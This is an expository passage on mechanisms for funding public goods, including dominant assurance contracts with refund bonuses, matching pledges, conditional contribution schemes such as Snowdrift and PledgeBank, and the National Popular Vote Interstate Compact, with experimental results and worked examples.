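Reputation gives creators a reason to deliver if they plan to return. Only 19% of people who had backed a failed project would support the same creator again, while 73% would back another project on Kickstarter. Failure therefore hurts the creator much more than the platform, which is best placed to change the payment rules. Reputation is also a weak incentive for someone who needs the money only once. Steamforged's difficulties show that even an established publisher can fall behind.

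### Programs that act and programs that pay

In Tennenholtz's model, a program's output is the player's action, so the five identical programs put their points directly into the pot, and there is no creator who could take the points and do nothing.

Suppose the programs instead give 10 points each to an organizer, who is supposed to produce the same benefit of 30 points for each player. If the organizer delivers with probability *q*, each player expects 30*q* points, compared with 10 from keeping their points. Contributing is worthwhile if *q* is more than one third, and at Mollick's failure rate of 9% each player would expect 27.3 points. A player still does worse by free riding, so the contributors can cooperate even if the organizer is fairly unreliable, but their programs don't make the organizer more reliable.

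The players could close this gap by making the organizer a sixth player, with a program that they can read and that does the work. This is feasible for work a program can carry out, such as releasing data or running a computation, but not for printing a board game, which a program could only order somebody else to do. Holding back part of the payment in a smart contract would help, but someone would still have to report whether the games arrived, because the code can't check that.

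## Dominant assurance contracts: paying contributors when a campaign fails

Pledging to a campaign that fails wastes a little time, even if the pledge is refunded. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed compensating people for this. In his scheme, the organizer promises to pay everyone who pledged a refund bonus, on top of their refund, only if the campaign fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract because, on the right terms, pledging is the dominant strategy, meaning each person's best choice whatever the others do.

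### Ten villagers and a road

In an example adapted from Mowzer's *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* (2023), a builder offers to pave a village street for $90. The paved street is worth $15 to each of ten villagers, and pledging costs each of them $1 in time and fees. The builder will start only if all ten pledge, in which case each pays $9 and ends up $5 better off. If anyone doesn't pledge, the builder refunds the pledges and divides $20 equally among the people who made them.

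| Other villagers who pledge | Gain from pledging, no bonus | Gain from pledging, with bonus | Gain from holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1 | $19 | $0 |
| 4 | −$1 | $3 | $0 |
| 8 | −$1 | $1.22 | $0 |
| 9 | $5 | $5 | $0 |

Without the bonus, pledging is worthwhile only if the other nine pledge too, so nobody pledging is an equilibrium. With the bonus, pledging earns a villager at least $1.22 whatever the others do, so all ten pledge and the builder keeps the $20. Tennenholtz's programs can't remove the equilibrium in which nobody pledges. The bonus does remove it, but somebody has to risk money to offer it.

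Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, also explains why anyone would make such an offer. The villagers gain from pledging at any price below $14, so a builder without competitors could charge almost $14 and make nearly $50 in profit. Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to push the price down towards $9.

But the builder has to know what the road is worth to each villager. If one values it at only $5, they won't pay $9 for it. The other nine still pledge because they expect to collect the bonus, and the builder pays out $20 and doesn't pave the road.

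### When eight pledges are enough

Few organizers can require everyone who benefits to pay. Suppose the builder needs only eight pledges and charges each pledger $11.25. If six or fewer others pledge, the campaign fails either way, and a villager who pledges still earns at least $1.86. If exactly seven others pledge, an eighth villager can get the road built by pledging and gain $2.75. But if eight or nine others pledge, a villager gains $2.75 by joining and $15 by staying out. Pledging is no longer dominant, because a villager may free ride on a campaign that succeeds anyway.

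Tabarrok shows that in every equilibrium where nobody randomizes, exactly the required number of people pledge and the rest free ride. The village has 45 such equilibria, one for each possible group of eight, and the road gets built in all of them. But the villagers still have to work out which two get it for free. If they can't, and each decides at random with the same probability, then in equilibrium each pledges about 68% of the time and the campaign reaches eight pledges only about 34% of the time. This is still better than having no bonus, when the only equilibrium in which all ten behave alike is one where nobody pledges.

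If the builder could keep non-payers off the road, pledging would be a dominant strategy at any threshold, but the road would no longer be a public good.

Things get harder when the organizer doesn't know how much people value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The organizer who wants the highest profit then requires pledges from about half the group, and the campaign fails half the time, even though the example assumes that the good costs nothing to produce. The expected profit is

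*v* × *K* × (probability that exactly *K* people pledge)

where *K* is the threshold and *v* is the lowest value at which somebody pledges. Only the case of exactly *K* pledges counts, because only then is every pledge decisive.

With 100 people, *v* is about 50 cents, *K* is about 50 and the probability is about 8%, so the organizer expects to make $2 from a good worth $50 in total. With 10,000 people, the good is worth $5,000 and the organizer expects to make $20. Profit therefore grows with the square root of the group's size, as the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* points out, and not in proportion to it, as Tabarrok wrote. The post's author doubts that these contracts can raise much money unless the organizer can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The author suggests that advanced AI might make this easier through better predictions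 of agents' preferences and the use of agents whose code is open to inspection.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

A flat price is awkward when people value a good differently. In 2014, Zubrickas proposed letting people pledge any amount and, if the campaign fails, paying each of them a bonus equal to a fixed percentage of their pledge. Suppose five villagers value the $90 road at $20 each and the other five at $10 each, and ignore the cost of pledging.

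If the villagers expect the campaign to fail, each can earn a larger bonus by pledging more, so pledges rise until the total is close to $90. The bonus also limits how much anyone will pay. A villager who could make the campaign fail by pledging a cent less will do so if the bonus is more than the road's value to them minus their pledge. With a bonus rate *r*, a villager who values the road at *v* therefore pledges at most *v* / (1 + *r*).

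| Bonus rate | Most that a $20 villager will pay | Most that a $10 villager will pay | Most that all ten will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16.67 | $8.33 | $125 |
| 67% | $12 | $6 | $90 |
| 100% | $10 | $5 | $75 |

With a 20% bonus, the villagers can split the $90 in many ways and may fail to agree on one. At 67%, only one split is possible, and everyone pays in proportion to what the road is worth to them. At 100%, the road can't go ahead, because somebody always prefers to collect the bonus. The ideal rate is the total value of the good divided by its cost, minus one, so an organizer must know the total value to set it. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, note that Zubrickas's result assumes no uncertainty about this total.

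### Two minutes to reach 300

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first laboratory test in 2017, with players who pledged simultaneously. Tabarrok wrote in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) that bonuses increased the provision of public goods, but *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, which reports a separate set of experiments, describes the same results as showing no significant improvement in general, only in some special settings and periods.

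The 2021 experiment is closer to real crowdfunding, and its results are clearer. Groups of ten students saw two projects at a time and had two minutes to pledge to either. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars, and each student privately learned what it was worth to them, from 20 to 100. Everyone could see the running total, and nobody could withdraw a pledge. Some projects offered no bonus. Others paid a 20% bonus if they failed, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

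| | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost per project, including successes | 0 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| Average return to an organizer with costs of 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly. Their success rates did not differ significantly from each other, but the early bonus was much cheaper. When every pledge qualified, 40% of projects failed, and organizers owed about 54 in bonuses on each failed project. When only early pledges qualified, 33% failed, and organizers owed about 39 on each. These failure rates are high, since everyone in the group wanted the good and, in theory, organizers never have to pay a bonus on a worthwhile project.

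Bonuses on all pledges gave students no reason to pledge early. Among campaigns that reached the point where one person could profitably cover the remaining amount, the median took 110 of the 120 seconds to get there, which left little time to sort out who would do it. With early bonuses, the median was 58 seconds.

Even without a bonus, students were less likely to pledge in the second minute when others had pledged little in the first. Cason and colleagues prove that early pledges shouldn't affect the chance of success if people respond only to their payoffs, since everyone gets a refund if the campaign fails. They attribute the effect to conditional cooperation, in which students took a slow start as a sign that others were free riding.

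They also argue that refund bonuses can pay for themselves. In their calculations, the early bonus does, but only because the threshold is higher than the cost and the organizer keeps the difference, which comes from the backers of successful projects. When costs were 273, the organizer gained about 1 experimental dollar more per project with the early bonus than with no bonus, well within the margin of error. Bonuses on all pledges left the organizer worse off than no bonus. A smaller early bonus of 10% cost less but had little effect, and 49% of projects were funded.

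The experiment probably also overstates how well refund bonuses work outside the laboratory. Failed projects without a bonus raised 71% of their target on average, whereas most failed Kickstarter campaigns raise 20% or less. Every project in the laboratory was worth at least 469 to the group. A bonus can help people coordinate to fund a project they want, but it can't create demand for a project that few people want or have heard of.

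In the laboratory part of *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, groups of five to seven people could fund up to six units of a good, each worth less to them than the last. One scheme covered the first three units and paid a 14-token bonus to anyone who had bid at least 14 tokens on a unit that went unfunded. It raised the success rate from 80% to 95% for the first unit, from 53% to 77% for the second and from 13% to 45% for the third. The other four bonus schemes left the organizer with a loss.

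### What a bonus tells backers

A refund bonus costs an organizer more if the campaign is likely to fail, so offering one may signal that the project is good. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) compare the bonus to a warranty, which costs a manufacturer less if its products are good. They tested the idea on investments with a financial return.

In each round, two students acting as investors could each put $1 into a project, which went ahead only if both did. A good project earned each of them $3, and a bad one lost them their $1. An investor who stayed out earned a safe $1.50. Of the projects, 43% were good. The entrepreneur, the student running the project, knew whether it was good. Investors weren't told, but each had a 25% chance of receiving a warning if it was bad. If only one of them invested, that investor got the $1 back, plus another $1 from the entrepreneur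 where there was a bonus.

In some sessions entrepreneurs chose whether to offer a bonus, and in others a computer assigned bonuses at random. Comparing the two separates the effect of what a bonus signals about a project from the appeal of the money itself. Entrepreneurs who had the choice offered a bonus on 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Investors funded 46% of the good projects in these sessions, compared with 17.5% when bonuses were random. They funded about 13% of bad projects in both types of session.

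So the signal helped good projects without helping bad ones, but it was far from reliable. The figures imply that a bonus raised the chance that a project was good from 43% to about 63%. The theory predicts that some bad projects will offer bonuses too. If only good ones did, investors would trust every bonus, and entrepreneurs with bad projects would profit by offering one.

The argument also needs some backers to find out which projects are bad. If none do, bad projects attract as many pledges as good ones, and their organizers can expect to pay no more in bonuses. A bonus is a sign that the organizer expects people to pledge, which doesn't mean the organizer can deliver. Cason and colleagues mention the Coolest Cooler as an example of the problem they want to solve, but its campaign was so popular that its founder could have promised a generous bonus without having to pay it.

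### Trials with real money

*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* reports a 2014 field experiment in Rhode Island. Researchers mailed 2,000 letters asking residents to help pay a farmer to leave a ten-acre hayfield uncut while bobolinks, a declining songbird, nested there. Leaving the field uncut would cost about $5,000. Some letters promised that if the campaign failed, anyone who had given at least a stated minimum would receive $20 or $40 on top of a refund. The researchers raised $4,377 from 66 people. The bonuses had no significant effect on how many people gave, but with 66 gifts spread over five versions of the letter, only a very large effect would have shown up.

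Most other trials have been small campaigns by enthusiasts. In January 2023, Arjun Panickssery, a writer on internet forums, offered to review a book by Steven Pinker if ten people sent $20 each, and to send back $25 each if fewer did. Nine people paid, so Panickssery lost $45. Mowzer, who knew of three other attempts, blames the lack of a public running total. If people had seen that the campaign needed one more pledge, somebody would probably have made it.

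Later that year, Mowzer used one of these contracts to raise money for a website that would offer them. The goal of $629 came from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the campaign would succeed. The market had given it a 45% chance at that goal and a 30% chance at $829. Mowzer received $2,172.67.

That result is better evidence of enthusiasm for the idea than of the bonus's effect. Contributions rose sharply after Tabarrok endorsed the campaign in Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023). People also kept giving after the campaign had reached its goal, when they could no longer receive a bonus and the project no longer depended on their money.

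The website, EnsureDone, opened in November 2023 with three projects, according to Mowzer's *Update #2 to "Dominant Assurance Contract Platform"*. One early campaign was for $1,000 to test whether releasing sulfur into the atmosphere would reflect more sunlight. The campaign failed, and Marginal Revolution's *World's First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024) reports that the backers earned a bonus.

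| Campaign | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to the Center for Election Science | Not given | Succeeded, with $300 from 20 people |
| Book review | $200 | Failed with nine of ten pledges |
| Dark mode for Manifold, a prediction market site | 2,500 in play money | Failed, but the site added it anyway |
| Dinner at a house in Berkeley | $700 | Failed, with payment links broken for the first few days |
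| Mowzer's website | $629 | Succeeded, with $2,172.67 |
| Sulfur test | $1,000 | Failed |

We can learn very little about the mechanism from two successes in six campaigns, since nobody ran the same campaigns without a bonus. The dark mode case does show a weakness that theory leaves out. The threat to withhold the good has to be credible, because people who suspect that the organizer will go ahead anyway have less reason to pledge.

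A newer site, Piecely, sells encrypted digital content through several funding schemes, including a dominant assurance contract. According to HN Showcase, only people who paid can decrypt it. This is Tabarrok's easier case, in which non-payers get nothing and pledging is the dominant strategy at any threshold.

Tabarrok remains enthusiastic about refund bonuses. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that they work, but the evidence he gave was still from laboratory experiments.

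### Pledging in the hope of failure

People might pledge to projects they don't want, just to collect the bonus. With a 20% bonus, somebody who pledges $50 to a project that is worthless to them gains $10 if it fails and loses $50 if it succeeds, so they make money on average only if the chance of failure is above 83%. In general, the chance has to exceed 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the bonus as a fraction of the pledge. A 100% bonus would therefore attract such pledges whenever failure was more likely than success.

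The contract is partly meant to work this way. If enough people pledge in the hope of collecting the failure bonus, their pledges push the campaign over the threshold and they have to pay. This helps the organizer, but it could also fund a useless or harmful project. All the projects in Cason and colleagues' 2021 experiment were worth funding, so it leaves open how well bonuses separate good projects from bad ones.

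People who pledge only to collect the bonus are the biggest problem near the deadline, when the result is almost certain. Paying the bonus only on early pledges removes this opportunity. Pledges also have to be properly binding, which Kickstarter's are not. If a Kickstarter campaign offered a bonus, people could pledge to every doubtful campaign that did so and cancel if one started to do well. Panickssery avoided this by taking the money in advance, and the Rhode Island researchers by requiring cheques.

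### Who pays, and why platforms have stayed away

The organizer normally funds the bonus. At a rate of 20%, somebody trying to raise $10,000 has to be ready to lose nearly $2,000. LessWrong commenter hiblick sees this as the main obstacle, because an organizer with a plain assurance contract loses nothing if the campaign fails. The people who most need crowdfunding may be the least able to set money aside. Mowzer suggests that investors or advertisers could put up the bonus in return for a share of what successful campaigns raise.

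A platform could pay the bonuses instead, but organizers could then launch projects that nobody wanted, have friends pledge to them and share the bonuses. Even without such fraud, the platform would lose money at the success rates in the 2021 experiment. With Kickstarter's 5% fee, it would pay out 12.8 experimental dollars per project in early bonuses and earn only about 4 more in fees.

Securities law is another deterrent. Under the Howey test in the United States, an arrangement is a security, and therefore subject to strict rules, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Mowzer argues that refund bonuses don't meet this test because backers make no profit from others' work when the project succeeds, and the profit they make when it fails doesn't come from anybody's work. A commenter replied that people who pledge because they expect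 failure are hoping to profit from the organizer's effort in setting up the contract. This forum debate doesn't settle the legal question, but the uncertainty alone could put off a large company. Another commenter considers this uncertainty the main reason why no crowdfunding platform has used refund bonuses.

The offer also looks suspicious. The most popular comment on the Berkeley dinner campaign called it a scam, and the next most popular asked whether it was illegal. Mowzer agrees that public distrust and confusion are the main problem, and estimates the fees at about 10%, somewhat more than ordinary crowdfunding sites charge.

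Mowzer originally believed that people didn't use these contracts because they had never heard of them. That can't fully explain why the platforms don't offer such contracts, because Tabarrok has said he approached some of them. A co-founder and a vice president of Kickstarter also commented on the 2021 paper, according to its acknowledgments.

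## Matching pledges, with and without a lead donor

A matching pledge is a promise to give in proportion to what others give. It increases what each contribution achieves, whereas a refund bonus changes what contributors receive if a campaign fails. If a donor promises to match gifts to a school one for one, a parent who gives $50 brings the school $100. The pledge has no threshold, so if people give less than hoped, the match is smaller.

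### Matching rates first, contributions second

As the earlier prisoner's dilemma showed, mutual promises to match don't determine the outcome. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, avoids this by splitting the decision into two stages. Players first commit to matching rates, and then each chooses a flat contribution. Each player pays their own flat contribution plus the promised share of everyone else's. Since players match only flat contributions, and not each other's matching payments, the total is always definite.

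In the five-player pot with a return of 0.6, suppose each of the other four players matches at rate *b*. A player who gives one flat point adds 1 + 4*b* points to the pot and gets back

0.6 × (1 + 4*b*)

If *b* is above one sixth, this is more than the 1 point the player gives up. At a rate of 20%, for example, a flat point returns 1.08 points. If all five players each give about 5.6 points flat, each owes another 4.4 in matches, so all 50 points go into the pot and each player ends with 30.

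The rates also have to be worth promising. If one player refuses to match while the rest stay at 20%, the other four get back only 0.96 points for each flat point and stop giving them. The player who refused then ends with at most 10.8 points. But if that player matches at 10% instead, the others still get back 1.02 points for each flat point, so they keep giving and the player saves some points. Self-interested players would therefore tend to lower their rates towards one sixth, where any further cut ends the cooperation.

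Guttman's model predicts that identical players with full information will provide the efficient amount without coercion. *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman 1982) extends it to players who want more of the public good as they get richer. Without this income effect, the equilibrium matching rate approaches one for one. In a group of five, a member who buys a unit of the public good then pays a fifth of its cost, which is efficient because all five benefit equally. Income effects make matching less profitable, so the group provides less.

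Guttman relies on reputation to explain why anyone would honour a match after the others have paid. The players meet repeatedly with no known end, so they have a reputation to protect. Guttman's later paper, *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, reports a laboratory test that supported the approach over the standard theory, in which players take each other's contributions as given. People gave more when others did, and total contributions fell at first and then recovered.

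### When only one side can commit

Guttman's result holds only if every player can commit. In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) work out what happens when only one can. They imagine two countries, Rome and Greece, that each divide their wealth between a shared public good and their own consumption. The table applies their formulas to identical countries with 12 units of wealth each. A country's score is the amount of the public good multiplied by the country's own consumption.

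| Commitments | Rome gives | Greece gives | Public good | Rome's score | Greece's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Both commit to matching rates | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| Only Rome commits to a matching rate | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| Only Rome commits, using a threshold | 3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 36 |

When only Rome can commit, it offers to match Greece's contributions at 50% and gives nothing directly. Greece raises its contribution from 4 to 6, but the public good grows by only 1 unit because Rome gives less than it did without commitments. Greece ends up worse off than if neither had committed. A donor can therefore use a seemingly generous match to shift the burden to others.

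With a threshold, Rome promises 3 units if Greece gives at least 9, and nothing otherwise. Greece would give 6 on its own and score 36, so it loses nothing by accepting. The public good reaches the efficient 12 units, but Rome takes the entire gain. Rome can do this only if it would really give nothing after a refusal. If both countries would instead go back to giving 4 units each, Greece needs a score of at least 64 to accept, and Rome's score drops to 80, slightly less than it gets from the match.

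Boadway and colleagues add that a one-sided threshold pledge also works among many countries if one of them makes its contribution depend on the total from all the others. But if two countries both contribute to a second public good later, without commitments, they adjust those later contributions until they cancel out any effect of a match or threshold on the first.

### Fifty thousand letters

In most real matching pledges, only the lead donor commits in advance. This donor, usually somebody wealthy, promises to match other people's gifts up to a maximum.

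In the five-player pot, a single lead donor has to match gifts at more than two thirds before the others gain by giving. At 70%, each point they give returns 1.02 points to the giver, whatever the rest do, until the lead donor's 10 points run out. By then, the others have given 14.3 points and the pot holds 24.3. This is well short of 50, but nobody has to believe that others will contribute. A lead donor with a fixed budget should offer the lowest rate that works, because a higher rate uses up the budget after fewer gifts. At one for one, the lead donor's money runs out after 10 points of gifts, and at three to one after 3.3.

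Fundraisers have usually assumed that higher rates bring in more. To find out, Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to 50,083 people who had previously given to a liberal American charity that worked on civil liberties. They randomly chose 33,396 of them to receive an offer from a fellow member to match their gifts. The rest got the same letter without the offer. These are the results for the following month:

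| Match offered | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised per letter, excluding the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $45.54 | $0.81 |
| $1 per dollar | 2.1% | $45.14 | $0.94 |
| $2 per dollar | 2.3% | $45.34 | $1.03 |
| $3 per dollar | 2.3% | $41.25 | $0.94 |

Offering a match raised the amount given per letter by 19% and the share of people who gave by 22%. The differences in giving between the three match rates were not statistically significant. It also made little difference whether the letter stated a maximum match of $25,000, $50,000 or $100,000, or stated no maximum.

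If the lead donors paid in full, each matching dollar brought in only about 13 cents of additional gifts with a one-to-one match, and about 4 cents with a three-to-one match. Almost all of the increase came from states that George W. Bush had won in 2004, where the match raised the amount given per letter by 55%, so the 19% average may be a poor guide to other charities.

These donors did not respond as players in Guttman's game would. Someone who gets back a tenth of a cent for each dollar given to a national charity would break even only with a match of 999 to 1. They must have had other reasons to give, and a match could appeal to those. Karlan and List suggest that a match may signal that the charity is trustworthy or that it needs the money now. People may also get satisfaction from taking part, however much their gift achieves. Any of these would explain why a match increases giving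 but a larger match doesn't increase it further.

### Later trials of matching

Later evidence is mixed. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors to a charity and offered to match each dollar given with either a dollar or a third of a dollar. They found only weak evidence that matching increased giving. Some versions of the letter reduced it, such as one that combined the smaller match with a high example gift of $75.

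Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, pooled 137 estimates from 26 papers on matches and on rebates, which refund part of a gift to the donor. Both lower the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive one dollar. The price elasticity is the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in that price. For matches, the average elasticity of the total that charities received was −2.44. That total includes the match, which makes donors' response look stronger than it was. Even if a one-for-one match had no effect on what donors gave, the charity's income would double when the price halved, and the elasticity would be −2.

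Donors' own giving responded much less. Across matches and rebates together, the average elasticity was about −0.5, or −0.29 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found little. At those elasticities, a one-for-one match raises other people's giving by about 25% or 14%. Results vary so much between studies that a new one could easily find a decrease. More than half of the studies also gave participants the money to donate, and people may give such money more freely than their own.

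A match may also bring gifts forward instead of adding to them. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier with students in Zurich. A 50% match made students more likely to give, but over the longer run those offered a match gave less than those who weren't.

### Would the lead donor have given anyway?

A matching pledge is conditional only if the lead donor keeps the money when others don't give. Suppose a lead donor has set aside $50,000 for a one-for-one match, and other people give $40,000. If the pledge is conditional, the charity receives $80,000 and the lead donor keeps $10,000. If the lead donor hands over the full $50,000 anyway, the charity receives $90,000. Each dollar from the other donors then adds only one dollar, although they were told it would add two.

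Both the charity and a lead donor who cares about it would prefer the second outcome, at least once the other gifts are in. That makes the threat to withhold the money hard to believe, as with the website feature that developers added after a campaign to fund it had failed. A lead donor could make the pledge more credible by promising in advance to give any unmatched money to another cause, and then publishing how much went there.

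Karlan and List confirm that the lead donors in their experiment had made conditional agreements, but the people who got the letters couldn't check this. Some may have taken the offer for a marketing trick and assumed that the lead donor would pay regardless or never pay. Either belief would weaken the response, so a match that people could verify might do better than 19%.

In cases in between, the lead donor might otherwise have given the money to a different charity. Other people's gifts then do bring the first charity more, but partly at the second one's expense. The chance to match others may also lead some lead donors to give more, as David Reinstein points out in a 2021 comment on the forum post *Does donation matching work?* An experiment that measures only the response to the letters would miss this benefit.

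A lead donor who intends to give regardless can simply announce the gift. Fundraisers call this seed money, and it may work as well as a match. Karlan and List cite a trial with 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in which seed money worked well and a one-for-one match less well, though the estimates were too imprecise to settle which is better. Seed money also helps a project that needs a minimum sum, because it reduces the amount everyone else has to raise.

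### X euros from X people

Donors can also make their gifts conditional on each other's, without a lead donor. Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker tried this in "Your contribution squared", their Ukraine fundraiser based on the conditional contribution mechanism. Participants promised to give X euros if at least X people promised to give at least X euros each.

If exactly 50 people promise €50, the fundraiser collects €2,500, the square of 50. If one of them drops out, nobody has to pay, so each person's €50 pledge determines whether the full €2,500 is raised. If 60 people promise €50, any ten can leave without affecting the rest, and free riding becomes tempting again. But if all 60 raise their promise to €60, every pledge is necessary again, and the total rises from €3,000 to €3,600.

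Promises of different sizes can work together, though not always well. Suppose five people promise €2, €3, €3, €3 and €10. Four of them have promised at least €3, so the three €3 promises fall due, as does the €2 promise. The €10 promise lapses because it needs ten people. The fundraiser collects €11, but nothing from the person who promised €10, who could have contributed by also making a smaller promise.

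The campaign raised more than €60,000. If everyone had paid the same amount, that would be about 245 people giving €245 each, though Oechssler doesn't report the number of donors. The organizers didn't run an ordinary appeal alongside it for comparison, so the total shows that people are willing to use such a rule, but not that it made them give more.

### Donations that grow with the crowd

Snowdrift.coop, a platform for funding freely available work such as open-source software, uses a similar rule without a threshold. Each patron of a project pays a tenth of a cent for every patron the project has. With 1,000 patrons, each pays $1 and the project receives $1,000. With 5,000, each pays $5 and the project receives $25,000. Someone who joins 1,000 others pays about $1, and the others together pay about $1 more, so they match the newcomer's contribution one for one.

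The same rule raises very little for small projects, since 100 patrons would give only $10 in total. Patrons can also limit what they pay, which protects them if a project becomes popular. But once many have reached their limits, a new patron brings in less matching money from the others.

A proposal called mutual matching would increase the match as more people join. The organizer publishes a schedule that sets out what each person will pay for every possible number of participants. Here is an example with three people, in which leverage means the amount that one person's participation adds to the total, divided by what that person pays:

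| Participants | Each pays | Total | Added by each participant | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 | 1 |
| 2 | $15 | $30 | $20 | 1.33 |
| 3 | $30 | $90 | $60 | 2 |

With three participants, anyone who withdrew would save $30 but reduce the total from $90 to $30. Each participant can therefore truthfully say that their decision to join raised an extra $60. But these claims overlap, and adding them would give $180, twice what the group raised. In the five-player pot, a self-interested player needs leverage of more than 1.67, the amount that four matches at one sixth provide.

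High leverage requires payments that rise steeply with the size of the group. To keep leverage at *L* in a large group of *n* people, each person's payment has to grow in proportion to

*n*^(*L* − 1)

Snowdrift's leverage is about 2, so each patron pays twice as much when the number of patrons doubles. At a leverage of 3, each would pay four times as much, and at 5, sixteen times. If leverage rises steadily with the number of participants, payments grow exponentially. An organizer who expects 200 people and gets 400 may therefore have to send bills that nobody is willing to pay. The organizer can cancel the scheme above a certain number of participants, but then the project would get nothing if too many people joined. Mutual matching is best suited to groups of predictable size, such as the members of a club. It was untested when first proposed.

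### Promises that nobody collects

PledgeBank, a British website that closed in 2015, let users promise to do anything they liked if a certain number of others joined in. The user would then look for people to sign. *I'll do it, but only if you do it too*, a blog post about the site, gives the example of someone who promised £100 towards a gardening cooperative if ten other people with links to it did the same, which would raise £1,100 in total.

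Nothing made the signers pay. The site collected signatures rather than money, and its operators relied on the idea that people with a slight wish to do something are more likely to act once they know others will too. Conditional cooperators think this way, but here the condition is only that others have signed, whether or not they have acted. A signer who suspects that the others won't pay has as much reason to hold back as before.

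A count of successful pledges would therefore show only how often enough people signed. According to the blog post, nobody can be sure that the signers carried out their promises, and it gives no figures on how many did. The 5% who backed out of Traverse City's windmill scheme are a poor guide to how many PledgeBank signers did the same, because those customers were dealing with their own electricity company, which is a much stronger tie than a signature on a website. One advantage of PledgeBank's looseness was that people could promise things that no escrow account can hold, such as an afternoon's volunteering.

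### What each pledge asks of the others

People who contribute towards a threshold have to judge how many others will join. Donors need less foresight with a matching pledge, because they can work out what their gift will achieve from the match rate alone, provided the match is genuine and the matching money hasn't run out.

A matcher's bill depends on how much others give, whereas someone who pledges $50 towards a threshold will pay either $50 or nothing. A lead donor can cap the match, but other donors then need to know how much of it is left. They couldn't learn this from Karlan and List's letters, but they could from a public running total.

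Setting a good threshold also takes more knowledge of the other side than setting a good matching rate. In the example of Rome and Greece, if Rome overestimates what Greece will accept and demands 9.5 units instead of 9, Greece refuses and gives 6 on its own, so the public good falls from 12 units to 6. If Rome mistakenly offers a 40% match rather than 50%, the public good falls only from 9 units to about 8.8. A match is therefore safer when Rome is unsure what Greece will accept, even though a well-chosen threshold produces more of the public good.

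Schemes among equals also require trust in the count of participants. Suppose the owner of a Snowdrift project with 1,000 real patrons secretly signs up 100 fake ones. Each patron's payment rises from $1.00 to $1.10, so the real patrons pay $100 more in total, while the $110 from the fake accounts goes back to the owner, less fees. Quadratic funding, in which a central fund favours projects with many separate donors, has the same weakness. Kickstarter creators can use a friend's account to push a campaign over its threshold, but that doesn't increase what any backer has agreed to pay.

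## The National Popular Vote compact and conditional climate pledges

Governments can write conditional commitments into law. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among American states to let the nationwide vote decide who becomes president, and no member has to act on it until enough states have passed it.

### How the compact works

Americans choose their president through 538 electors. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 to become president (Pantazi, 2026, *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*). A candidate can therefore win with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as George W. Bush did in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016.

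The Constitution lets each state's legislature decide how to appoint its electors. A state joins the compact by enacting its 888-word text. After an election, officials in each member state would add up the votes from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, including those that haven't joined, and appoint the electors of the candidate with the highest total. If the member states together hold at least 270 electors, that candidate would win.

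A state that gave its electors to the national popular vote winner on its own would have little to gain. If California had done so in 2004, it would have given its 55 electors to George W. Bush, who won the national vote, although 55% of its voters preferred John Kerry. In a year when the Democrat won the national vote, California would probably have backed the Democrat anyway. Under the compact's condition, as with an assurance contract, a state that joins gives up almost nothing until there are enough members to get the result they want.

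### A law that refers to other laws

The compact takes effect when states with a majority of the electoral votes "have enacted this agreement in substantially the same form". The condition on a crowdfunding pledge refers only to a total of money. This one refers to the text of other states' laws, which contain the same condition, so it is closer to Tennenholtz's programs than any crowdfunding pledge is. Written in the style of those programs, it comes to this:

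*If laws substantially the same as this one are in effect in states with at least 270 electors, appoint the national winner's electors. Otherwise appoint electors in the usual way.*

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, the compact can work when some states don't join and when the members' texts differ slightly. The Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* has "six months" and "President" where the Massachusetts Legislature's version has "6 months" and "president". A program that compared the two texts character by character would treat them as different, and neither law would count towards the other's threshold. Human readers can ignore such differences, but the compact has no rule for who decides when a difference is too large. If states disagreed, a court would probably have to settle it.

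Under a second clause, the compact governs a presidential election only if its members still hold a majority of the electoral votes on July 20 of that year. They could lose their majority if a census reduced their share of electors, if Congress enlarged the House of Representatives, or if a state withdrew. The compact would then stay in force but have no effect on that election.

### Who has joined

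Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have joined the compact since the campaign began in 2006. They hold 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. *Is this the end of the Electoral College?* (Kaback, 2026) gave the same totals on December 4, 2026. The three latest members are Minnesota (2023), Maine (2024) and Virginia, whose governor signed the bill in April 2026, soon after Democrats gained full control of the state government.

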